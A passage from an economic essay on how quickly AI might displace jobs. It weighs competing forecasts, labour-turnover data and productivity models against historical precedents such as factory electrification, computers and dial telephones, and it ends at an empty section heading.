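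Even if demand grows, people whose tasks disappear have to be able to do the remaining ones. The model treats labor as a single pool at a single wage, so in it a letter writer can become a claims investigator immediately and at no cost. In an American labor force of about 170 million, automating a fifth of all work would mean moving the equivalent of 34 million people into other tasks. Particular occupations could therefore lose jobs rapidly even if the economy as a whole takes a long time to transform.

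Competition can also speed up displacement when existing firms are slow to change. Deming and colleagues describe how Amazon and other online retailers used earlier forms of AI to set prices, recommend products and manage inventory, and took business from large stores. The United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, a fall of 25 percent, which the economists think was probably due to better online retail technology. This is good evidence that an industry can change faster than its existing firms reorganize. But the fall took ten years, and online retail was already well established when it began, so it does not support a timetable of two or three years. Some of the work also moved to delivery drivers and warehouse staff.

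### What would count against the slow view

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own progress, would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended their framework "unless and until" such a break occurs, but added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization that will test for progress toward recursive self-improvement. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced.

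Recursive self-improvement would be evidence about what AI can do, but the slow view is mainly about what happens afterward, so software releases would be a better test. If AI only speeds up the writing of code, releases can rise by at most about 36 percent by the calculation above, or roughly 50 percent if developers move their freed hours to other tasks. If releases doubled over the next year or two with the same number of developers and no rise in serious failures, agents would almost certainly have taken over part of the deciding and delivering that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to resist automation.

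Changes in regulated or high-stakes work would be even stronger evidence against the slow view. If hospitals replaced their old statistical tools with modern AI within a few years, or insurers let AI agents approve large payments without a person checking each one, safety and organizational limits would be weaker than that view assumes.

Announced layoffs are weaker evidence of displacement because a company can cut jobs before AI is able to do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had made them because of AI already in use.

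Employment in the most exposed occupations is a better guide to the pace of replacement. Narayanan and Kapoor report an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that the number of American software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that gap persisted, employment after five years would be about 14 percent lower than it would have been without AI, and after ten years about 26 percent lower. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, so the true gap may be smaller. A gap of that size in one occupation is consistent with a transition that takes decades. If it widened to 10 points a year and appeared in accounting, marketing and customer service as well, the claim that replacement will take many decades would be very hard to defend.

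## The case that hiring falls first and total employment later

A gap of 3 percentage points a year in one occupation, like the one among American software engineers, barely shows in national employment figures. Some economists expect many changes of this kind. In their view, particular occupations may shrink within a few years while total employment changes slowly, and the first sign is that employers leave jobs unfilled. This view lies between Amodei's forecast and that of Narayanan and Kapoor.

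Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, has contributed to both halves of the argument. With Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, he showed how the investment a new technology requires delays its effect on measured productivity. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that he and other co-authors found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

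The labor economist Guy Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects the change to take years and probably decades, in "a very long sequence of irregularly staggered occasionally-rapid transitions." He is fairly confident that AI won't cause unemployment that is as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and lasts longer. But he expects lower pay and costly job changes for many workers, and he expects most of the disruption to come from new duties within existing roles. His post lists his judgments rather than study results, and he warns readers not to trust confident predictions, including his own.

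A hypothetical example shows how job losses can be fast in each occupation but slow across the economy. Suppose 25 occupations each hold 1 percent of American jobs. Every year AI reaches one more of them, which then loses 40 percent of its jobs over three years. This removes 0.4 percent of all jobs a year, or about 640,000 out of 159 million, and the losses take 27 years to finish. American employers laid off or discharged 21.2 million people in 2025, so even if they made all 640,000 cuts through dismissals, the annual total would rise by only 3 percent.

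### How an employer can shrink without layoffs

If an employer stops hiring and a share q of its remaining staff leaves each year, the share of its original headcount left after t years is (1 − q)^t. With turnover of 30 percent, the employer shrinks by 30 percent in one year without dismissing anyone. With turnover of 8 percent, the same reduction takes about 4.3 years.

The table applies the same reasoning to monthly figures for 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). It counts quits, retirements and other departures, but not layoffs or discharges.

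| Industry | Staff who leave each month | Cut after one year without hiring | Time to shrink by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | 4.3% | 41% | 8 months |
| Retail | 2.7% | 28% | 13 months |
| Professional and business services | 2.5% | 26% | 14 months |
| All industries | 2.2% | 23% | 16 months |
| Finance and insurance | 1.6% | 18% | 22 months |
| Information | 1.5% | 17% | 24 months |
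| Government | 1.1% | 12% | 32 months |

Attrition can therefore shrink a workforce quickly. An average insurer or bank could lose nearly a third of its staff in under two years without a layoff, if it didn't need to replace the people who left. Axios imagined employers cutting jobs this way when it described them deciding to "stop backfilling" positions. A low layoff rate is thus weaker evidence against fast displacement than it seems.

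The figures probably overstate how fast most offices could shrink. Industry averages include jobs that are refilled several times a year, and professional and business services includes temporary staffing agencies as well as law firms. An employer also can't choose who leaves, so it may lose investigators it needs instead of letter writers it doesn't. And if many employers stop hiring at once, workers have fewer jobs to move to, so fewer of them quit. In professional and business services, the monthly quits rate fell from 3.3 percent in 2022 to 2.3 percent in 2025. By the table's method, a 30 percent cut would take about 10 months at the 2022 rates and 14 months at the 2025 rates.

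When hiring stops, junior jobs empty faster than average, because people leave them by promotion as well as by quitting. If a consulting firm promotes its analysts after two years and hires the same number each year, one year without hiring halves the group, and the people who lose out are the graduates it would have hired.

National turnover figures fit this pattern, but they also fit other explanations. The monthly hiring rate fell from 4.2 percent in 2022 to 3.3 percent in 2025, while layoffs hardly changed. However, the hiring rate fell by a third in manufacturing and by only an eighth in finance and insurance, where generative AI can do far more of the work, so the general slowdown after the pandemic hiring boom must account for much of the fall.

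The latest figures suggest the opposite. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings in October 2026 rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, while the overall hiring rate stayed at 3.4 percent. The rise in openings is weak evidence of a recovery in hiring because openings are volatile. In January 2026, openings in finance and insurance rose from 129,000 to 313,000, but hires there fell from 136,000 to 113,000.

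### McCrory's argument from the July 2026 data

Peter McCrory's July 2026 essay is the most detailed case that AI has not yet raised unemployment. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory began with the whole labor market, where job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people and the share of prime-age people with a job was near its highest in decades. McCrory then compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that customers automate with Claude to workers whose jobs are less exposed. Unemployment had not risen faster among the more exposed workers.

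SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, similarly found that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

McCrory argues that AI has so far made skilled people more productive and has not replaced them. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) summarizes his evidence. People with six months' experience of Claude have more successful sessions with it, which suggests that the AI still needs help from its users. Output per hour grew by 2.0 percent a year from early 2022 to early 2026, compared with 1.6 percent before the pandemic, and it grew faster in sectors that use AI more.

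This evidence comes from people who use AI in their jobs. If an experienced accountant with Claude can do the work that used to need an assistant, AI has helped the accountant and displaced the assistant, but the records of Claude's use show only the first effect. McCrory does see a warning sign in the hiring of young workers for highly exposed roles, which has softened over the past year, though he finds it hard to separate AI's effect from those of the post-pandemic slowdown, tighter monetary policy and remote work.

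Lichtenberg presents the essay as a rebuttal of Amodei, McCrory's chief executive, but McCrory's and Amodei's forecasts could both turn out to be right because they cover different periods. McCrory does not expect AI to have raised unemployment noticeably by July 2027, whereas Amodei's original forecast runs to 2030. McCrory also accepts that growth could speed up sharply if AI begins to automate innovation.

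### A model in which losses come before new jobs

Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang estimate the delay between losing old work and gaining new work. They start with the spread of computers. American firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later held 42 percent of payroll jobs by 1998, while employment at older firms fell by 5.7 million. The two economists acknowledge that these figures do not show that computers caused the shift, since new firms replace old ones in every period.

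In their model, a person completes a task in one hour. AI completes it with some computing power and v hours of human checking and correction, and firms choose the cheaper method. If AI does a share a of the tasks, one unit of output needs

ℓ = 1 − (1 − v)a

hours of paid work. Suppose AI does 10 percent of the tasks and checking takes a fifth of the time the task used to take. Then ℓ is 0.92, and output has to rise by about 8.7 percent to keep everyone's hours the same. Esposito and Zhang then make AI 50 percent more efficient in its use of computing power and cut the effort of starting a new project by a quarter.

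In the short run, the result depends mostly on how quickly firms can sell more. A software company can answer support tickets with fewer people almost at once, but it needs time to find more customers. Esposito and Zhang assume, rather than estimate from data, that existing products close half the gap between their current and desired output in about three and a half years.

New products arrive too late to help at first. Founders often build them without pay, and they hire only when customers appear. Shortly after the improvement, the number of extra products on the market is roughly

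ΔM = ½ν × ΔE × t²

where ΔE is the number of extra projects started each year and ν is the yearly rate at which unfinished projects reach the market. With 200 extra projects a year and ν = 0.2, there are about 5 extra products after six months and 20 after a year.

In the long run, hours depend on whether people choose more leisure as their incomes rise. Esposito and Zhang assume that at a fixed wage, a 1 percent rise in consumption cuts the hours people want to work by about 0.3 percent. In the version of their model where firms can expand immediately, hours are 0.27 percent higher after 15 years. Without this income effect they would be 2.3 percent higher, and with a stronger one they would be 0.6 percent lower. That decline comes from people wanting to work less, so it isn't displacement in the usual sense.

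| How the gain arrives and how firms respond | Largest fall in paid hours | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| At once, and firms can sell more immediately | 0.07% | after 4.1 years |
| At once, and firms need time to sell more | 4.58% | after 3.0 years |
| At once, and existing products never sell more | about 4.6% | after 11.1 years |
| Over seven years, and firms need time to sell more | 0.23% | after 6.8 years |

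The same technology thus cuts paid hours about twenty times as much when it arrives suddenly. When it arrives gradually, firms find customers and launch products while the savings build up. Esposito and Zhang chose seven years to match the speed at which workers have taken up generative AI, but workers may start using a chatbot years before their office is reorganized.

The quick recoveries also depend on flexible pay. In the model, real wages fall by 9.2 percent immediately after the sudden gain, which encourages firms to expand. Few employers cut pay that fast, and if wages adjusted more slowly, hours would probably take longer to recover. The model also has a single household supplying one kind of paid labor, so it has no young workers, separate occupations or unemployment. It supports the claim that total employment moves little, but the evidence that hiring of young people falls first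 comes from studies such as Brynjolfsson's.

Both authors work at micro1, a company that supplies human experts to train and evaluate AI models, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University. Their employer benefits from the idea that AI creates paid work for people, and the paper counts this kind of contracting as new work. They publish their assumptions and show how the results change under different ones, so other economists can test how much those assumptions matter.

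### Why payroll totals can't separate a slow effect from none

In the seven-year case, paid hours fall by at most 0.23 percent. If the whole drop came from fewer jobs, that would be about 365,000 jobs over nearly four years, or 8,000 a month. Analysts expected the United States to add 80,000 jobs in November 2026, ten times as many. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of hires for April 2025 by 224,000.

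Comparing industries doesn't solve the problem. Esposito and Zhang examined 72 industries from late 2022 to early 2026. Existing workplaces in industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models lost 1.1 percentage points more employment than average, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Those figures are consistent with both the slow effect in their model and no effect at all.

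The payroll data up to early 2026 count against a sudden gain of the size modeled, since a 4.6 percent fall in hours would equal about 7.3 million jobs. Such a shock could still come later, and AI may improve by much more than the single 50 percent step in the model.

Payroll statistics can also overstate a dip in employment. If new work takes one to three years on average to move from founders and contractors onto payrolls, the 0.23 percent dip would appear as 0.6 to 1.0 percent, and the recovery would seem to come between 7.7 and 11.7 years after the start.

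### Where the three views part

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face about the same delays as earlier technologies did, while Amodei and Suleyman expect it to avoid many of them. Berger accepts a long delay for the economy as a whole but not for every occupation. Who is right depends on whether the old delays came from replacing buildings and machines, which AI mostly doesn't require, or from reorganizing people, which it may still require.

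In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, a gain from AI that spreads over two years cuts hours by 1.1 to 1.9 percent at worst when firms are slow to expand, enough to visibly stall payroll growth. If it spreads over five years or more, the fall never exceeds 1 percent. A few years' difference in how fast AI spreads could therefore determine whether the public notices a national jobs problem.

Amodei has called AI a "general labor substitute for humans," while McCrory thinks it mainly adds to what skilled people can do. Both could be true within one office, if senior staff gain and the firm recruits fewer juniors. Companies that have already given AI whole assignments provide more direct evidence of whether AI use leads to fewer jobs than surveys of how many people use it.

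Brynjolfsson already sees a loss of jobs to generative AI among young workers, while McCrory sees softer hiring but no clear cause. Brookings, a think tank, warns that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in employment data, and that exposed occupations also differ in how much they over-hired during the pandemic and how well they suit remote work. Pandemic over-hiring and remote work would become much less convincing explanations if the fall in hiring spread from people in their early twenties to experienced workers in the same occupations, and continued long after the pandemic hires had left.

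## Why electricity and computers took decades to pay off

Manufacturers first ran machines with electric motors in 1883, but American factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, but national productivity growth did not pick up until about 1996. People who expect AI to replace workers slowly base much of their case on these two delays. The computer delay is probably the better guide to AI, because computers and generative AI are both used mainly for office work.

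In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. Economists at the time were struggling to explain why computers had done so little for productivity, and David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

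In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel powered all the machines by turning metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop work in a whole room.

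The earliest electric factories kept this layout. Their owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. This could save money where a distant river supplied cheap power, but people on the factory floor worked as they had before.

During the 1890s some manufacturers switched to group drive, in which each motor turns a short shaft for a cluster of machines. General Electric used 43 motors at its plant in Schenectady, New York. Managers could shut off one department without stopping the others, and they could put related operations in the same room. Group drive remained common through the First World War.

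Unit drive, with a separate motor on each machine, did away with the shafts. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could move parts through the space where belts had hung. A breakdown stopped only one machine. Factories could also be lighter, single-story buildings, because the walls no longer had to support the shafts, as David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*.

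Lower power bills were a small part of the gain. Fuel for electricity made up between 0.5 and 3 percent of production costs, and group drive typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, so the saving was typically no more than 0.75 percent of total costs. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Enthusiasts probably reported their successes more often than their failures, but even a fraction of that gain would far exceed the saving on fuel.

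Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) contains the figures behind this table.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Yearly growth in output per hour over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 1899 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% |

A logistic curve through electricity's 1899 and 1929 shares of factory power takes about 31 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, assuming a ceiling of 100 percent. By 1919 more than half of factory power was electric, yet output per hour had grown no faster than when almost none of it was. Over the next decade, manufacturing output rose by 64 percent while hours worked fell by 5 percent. Starting from 1919 may exaggerate the acceleration a little, since wartime production had distorted that year. David and Wright fitted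 trend lines instead and still found productivity growth of 5.1 percent a year in the 1920s, compared with 1.5 percent from 1899 to 1914.

### Why factory owners waited

David and Wright attribute electricity's slow payoff mainly to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered plant costs $80 to run for each unit it makes. A new electric plant costs $65 per unit to run, plus $25 per unit for the building and machines, or $90 in total. The owner of the old plant saves $10 per unit by keeping it. A company building its first factory has to pay the $25 either way, so it chooses electricity at $90 over steam at $105. Existing firms switch only when the old plant wears out or a new one becomes much cheaper to run.

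Records from individual factories support this account. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) found that earlier investments had kept established North Carolina manufacturers from taking full advantage of electricity between 1905 and 1926. Such evidence is rare because the original returns of the national manufacturing census no longer exist, so Damron used reports from the state's labor department.

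Cheap power also came late. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves. The real price of electricity from utilities fell substantially after about 1914, and by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent of factory motor capacity. Toolmakers also needed time. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models to individual motors.

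Many manufacturers didn't know how to use the new equipment well. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company, an electric utility, began lending motors to manufacturers and sending engineers to install them for free. This cost the utility money, but customers who reorganized successfully would buy more electricity.

Countries that started later moved faster. Britain built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. By 1930 Japan was further along in the switch to electric power than the United States, partly because many of its small workshops skipped steam and went straight from hand tools to electric motors. This gives some support to Amodei's expectation that startups will overtake established companies.

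Electricity was one of several causes of the American boom. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended, so employers had more reason to save labor. The economist Richard Langlois, in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4323* (2023), gives more credit to Americans' willingness to let new firms displace old ones. In his view, growth was too widespread across sectors for electricity or the automobile to explain it.

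Electricity and a tolerant business climate would each have affected almost every industry, so the breadth of the growth cannot show how much each contributed. Evidence from abroad is more useful. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, also grew faster in British and Japanese manufacturing as factories there electrified. But its yearly growth rose by only 1.3 percentage points in Britain, compared with about 5 points in the United States, which leaves a large part of the American increase to be explained by wages, schooling and other domestic conditions.

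### The computer age and the productivity statistics

From 1973 to 1987, American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year, roughly half the rate of the preceding decades, even as companies bought more and more computers. Economists call this the Solow paradox, after the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Kishtainy 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*).

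Computers took decades to pay off partly because there were at first too few of them to affect the national figures. According to David and Wright, computers provided 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. They conclude that computers had spread through the economy by the late 1980s about as far as electricity had spread through factories by 1900.

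Companies also added computers to the old way of working, much as mill owners had attached a motor to the old shafts. In the 1980s, personal computers replaced the dedicated word processors that some offices had bought in the 1970s. The new machines were more flexible, but they also encouraged new tasks such as desktop publishing and designing presentations. Many large companies used personal computers as mainframe terminals, which needed only a small part of their capacity. Documents looked better and managers got more reports, but the way departments worked together hardly changed.

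Some benefits were never counted in the statistics. When an airline let customers book by telephone at any hour, customers benefited, but airlines' recorded output didn't rise.

Productivity growth then rose to nearly 3 percent a year between 1996 and 2004. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed about two thirds of the initial increase to information technology in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). They counted gains at both the companies that used computers and those that made them, and makers of chips and computers had improved especially fast.

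The upturn lasted less than a decade. Productivity growth fell back to about 1.5 percent a year from 2005 until the pandemic. John Fernald (2015) found that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. Those industries had probably finished making the largest improvements. If AI follows the same pattern, rapid change in office work could also end after some years, with people still doing part of the work.

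### Which companies gained from computers

Studies of individual firms show more clearly what delayed the gains. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over a single year, firms that bought more computers gained about as much as expected from any investment of that size. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large, most likely because firms spent the intervening years retraining staff and changing procedures.

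Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) studied about 300 large firms and found that computers added more to output in those that let teams manage their own work and gave employees more authority over decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1998) reported that firms with both computers and this kind of organization were about 5 percent more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers without reorganizing could do worse than firms that made neither change.

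In one of their cases, a manufacturer of medical products installed flexible, computer-controlled machines, but its experienced workers still avoided switching between products because that had been slow and costly on the old machines. Output improved only after managers moved the equipment to a new site with younger employees who had never learned the old habits. The results were so good that management had the windows painted black to hide the methods from competitors.

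The comparisons in these studies cannot prove that reorganization caused the gains, because well-run firms may both buy more computers and organize work better. The payoff from the same purchase also grew over several years, which is stronger evidence because good management alone would not explain it.

Reorganizing work around computers was expensive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports Goldman economist Elsie Peng's estimate that each dollar spent on computer and communications hardware required at least $1.70 of further investment in software, data systems and new ways of working. Spending on reorganization did not rise much until the mid-1990s, over a decade after personal computers went on sale. The industries that gained most were those that spent most on redesigning work, rather than those that bought hardware first.

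### How the productivity J-curve works

Complementary investment also distorts productivity statistics. If a company pays 20 employees to build a warehouse, statisticians count the warehouse as output. If it pays them to redesign how it handles insurance claims, statisticians generally count the wages and hours but don't count the new process as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that this makes productivity look too low at first and too high later.

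Let Y be the output that statisticians count and I the value of the investment they miss, so that total output is T = Y + I. The missed investment builds up a stock of intangible capital, U, such as better procedures and trained staff. Let s be the share of total output that U accounts for, a the growth in efficiency that does not come from U, and g the yearly growth rate of each quantity. If hours and machinery stay the same, total output grows at

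g(T) = a + s × g(U)

Growth in T is also the average of growth in Y and I, weighted by their size. Solving for the part that statisticians count gives

g(Y) = a + s × g(U) − (I/Y) × (g(I) − g(T))

While firms are rapidly expanding their reorganization work, g(I) is larger than g(T), and the last term lowers measured growth. Once that work slows, the last term becomes positive. By then the better procedures are also raising output, and statisticians who don't count U attribute its contribution to general efficiency.

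Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It moves a few of them to redesigning the work, and each year that one of them spends on this raises the company's output by 0.2 units in every later year.

| Year | Workers redesigning | Total output, including redesign | Output that statisticians count | Growth in measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | |
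| 1 | 2 | 100.0 | 98.0 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 100.4 | 96.4 | −1.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 101.2 | 95.2 | −1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 102.4 | 98.4 | +3.4% |
| 5 | 2 | 103.2 | 101.2 | +2.8% |
| 6 | 0 | 103.6 | 103.6 | +2.4% |
| 7 | 0 | 103.6 | 103.6 | 0.0% |

Measured productivity falls for three years, although total output never falls. Productivity then recovers quickly and levels off 3.6 percent higher. The rapid growth is temporary, which may partly explain why the computer boom faded.

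The same example shows why jobs might not disappear right away. If the company can sell only 100 units a year, it needs about 5 percent more workers in year 3, when six of them are working on the redesign, and about 3.5 percent fewer from year 6 onward.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that if official statistics had counted the intangible investment that went with computer hardware and software, measured US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been almost 16 percent higher. They inferred the value of that investment partly from companies' stock prices, so the estimate is too high if investors overvalued those companies.

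Peng found the J shape in data on American industries. Computers lowered productivity slightly for the first four years, raised it by a statistically significant amount only after eight, and had their largest effect, about 0.6 percentage points, in year 12. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the personal computer's launch in 1981, gains from AI would appear around 2030 and peak around 2034. But the same method would put the peak for computers in 1993, before the national upturn had begun, so these dates are only a rough guide.

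### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

American output per hour outside farming and government grew by 2.1 percent in 2025, according to *Productivity Increased in Q4*, a summary of the official figures in the trade publication Used Car News. It also grew by 2.1 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

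Quarterly productivity growth varies too much for a single quarter to show a trend. It was 5.2 percent at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2025, by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised figures, and 1.8 percent in the fourth. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth of 3.6 percent overall but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. Productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year ending in that quarter, so growth in the previous three quarters must have averaged about 1.6 percent.

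The productivity trend also depends on the starting date. Batten calculates in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that productivity grew 2.7 percent a year from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, but that period starts near a low point because productivity fell in 2022. Since the last business cycle peak, in late 2019, growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year, roughly half a percentage point faster than the pre-pandemic rate of about 1.6 percent. If output stayed the same, the faster growth would mean that about one more worker in 200 was not needed each year.

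AI may account for some of this improvement, but the timing does not fit the J-curve well, because firms reorganizing heavily around AI should look less productive in these years. Either AI already saves more labor than firms use to reorganize, or most firms have not started to reorganize, or the improvement has other causes. The improvement is also small enough for data revisions to matter. In March 2026 the bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity growth.

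### When waiting makes sense

Slow adoption may mean that organizations were right to wait, rather than that they found change difficult. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri made this argument in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), a study of why American farmers took from 1910 to 1960 to replace horses with tractors. In their model, farmers face no obstacles to buying a tractor and choose the cheaper method each year. The model still reproduces the slow spread because early tractors were poor and kept improving, and horses, which needed more labor, remained competitive until farm wages rose.

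A simple rule shows when waiting pays. Suppose a machine costs P and saves S a year, the interest rate is r, and the price falls by a share d each year. A buyer who waits a year loses S but saves rP in interest and dP on the price. It therefore pays to buy now only if

S > (r + d) × P

A $100,000 machine that saves $25,000 a year is worth buying at once if interest is 5 percent and the price falls 5 percent a year, because waiting a year gains only $10,000. If the price falls 30 percent a year, waiting a year gains $35,000, so the buyer should wait even though the machine would pay for itself in four years. Better quality has the same effect as a lower price.

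For electricity, the explanation that firms waited for lower prices overlaps with David's. It was sensible at the time to keep an old plant that still worked and to wait for cheaper power. The two explanations differ more for computers. A firm that waits until technology is cheap should gain soon after buying it, but Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that firms needed years to get the full benefit. Waiting can explain why firms bought late, but it explains much less of the delay after they bought.

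A chatbot subscription costs little and the customer can cancel it, so there is almost nothing to gain by waiting. A company has more reason to wait before connecting AI to its own systems. If a bank spends $5 million on software that compensates for the weaknesses of this year's model, next year's model may make much of it unnecessary. Rapid progress can therefore make companies postpone the deep changes that displace the most work. They might make those changes quickly once progress slows.

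The same reasoning could reduce hiring sooner. A trainee is also an investment, since an employer may need two years to recover the cost of training. An employer who thinks AI will do the work by then has a reason not to recruit, even if today's AI can't do it. This fits the view that hiring falls before total employment, though employers would hold back only if they were confident about future models.

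### Which causes of delay apply to AI

| Cause of delay | Electricity and computers | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Old buildings and machines still worked | Major cause for factories, minor for offices | Mostly does not apply, because AI runs on existing computers |
| Supply was missing or expensive | Utility power was costly until about 1914, and chips and telecom equipment until the 1990s | Applies little to chatbots, more to agents that use a lot of computing power |
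| Equipment did not fit the new technology | Toolmakers had to redesign machines around motors | Applies in part, because agents need logins, permissions and usable data |
| The technology became useful only when many others had it | Major cause for the internet | Mostly does not apply, because one firm can benefit alone |
| Waiting brought a better or cheaper product | Applied to both | Applies to custom systems, hardly at all to subscriptions |
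| Firms had to reorganize work and retrain people | Major cause for both | Applies |
| Statisticians missed the early investment | Applied to both | Applies to productivity figures, not to counts of jobs |

Several causes of the delays with electricity and computers are therefore weak for AI, and a delay as long as electricity's looks unlikely. A delay as long as the one with computers is harder to rule out, because offices did not need new buildings to use computers either, yet national gains came about 15 years after the personal computer. Expensive equipment and the small number of internet users explain some of that delay, but Peng considers reorganization the largest obstacle.

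Reorganization shows little sign of going faster this time. In Peng's figures, investment in AI hardware is growing faster than investment in computers did at the same stage, but spending on reorganizing work is growing more slowly than it did in the 1990s. Official statistics may miss some of that spending, and a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies about $280 billion of it in 2026.

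Staff may also resist AI. Lichtenberg cites an April 2026 survey of 2,400 office workers in which 29 percent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The AI company Writer, which sells to employers like theirs, helped run the survey, and "sabotage" could cover anything from damaging a project to ignoring a new tool. Electric motors and computers also threatened some jobs, so resistance isn't unique to AI.

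Kishtainy is more optimistic about speed. Steam power did little for British productivity until after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his engine, while information technology brought gains faster than any earlier technology of its kind. AI might be faster still. But whether information technology was faster depends on the starting date. Counting from the first commercial computers in the early 1950s, the delay was about 45 years, a little longer than for electric motors. Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product, which they date to 1977 for personal computers and 2019 for generative AI. By their count, personal computers took 19 years to bring gains. If AI took as long, its national productivity gains would begin around 2038.

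We can't use these dates to predict when jobs will disappear. During a J-curve, a technology's benefits can be missing from productivity statistics for years, but payroll records are a direct count of workers. To judge how quickly machines remove jobs, we need to look at the occupations that lost them.

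## How fast earlier machines removed jobs

Machines can eliminate jobs without raising productivity much. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates that automatic telephone switching saved American businesses less than 1.5 hours a year per telephone, and phone companies often raised their rates after installing it. Yet automatic switching eliminated most of the entry-level operator jobs in a city almost immediately.

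### Telephone operators, city by city

In 1920, telephone operators connected calls by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard after callers told them which number to reach. AT&T, which provided most American telephone service through regional companies, was about to become the country's largest employer, and operators made up around half of its staff. About 4 percent of young, white, US-born working women were operators. As many as 40 percent of operators left each year, so perhaps 14 percent of such women born around 1900 held the job at some point.

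Dial telephones let callers make local connections themselves. AT&T installed its first in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and then converted its network one exchange at a time. Each conversion took two to three years to prepare, but the changeover took a few minutes. The share of AT&T's telephones with dials reached 32 percent by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, changed over in 1978.

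Feigenbaum and Gross dated these conversions from company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where companies usually converted everyone at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had converted. They used census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare how employment changed after a city converted with how it changed in cities that still had operators. They also allowed for different trends in larger and smaller cities, because larger ones tended to convert first.

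After a city's telephone system converted to mechanical switching, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 dropped by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover. The total number of operators fell less, by nearly half, because companies still needed experienced women for long-distance calls, emergencies and directory inquiries.

High turnover let companies make part of this cut without dismissals. If 40 percent of operators leave each year, only 36 percent of the original staff remain after two years of preparation. A company that fills the vacancies with temporary workers can then cut more than half of its operators without dismissing any permanent staff. But older operators left less often, and many had expected to make a career of the job.

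### What happened to the women

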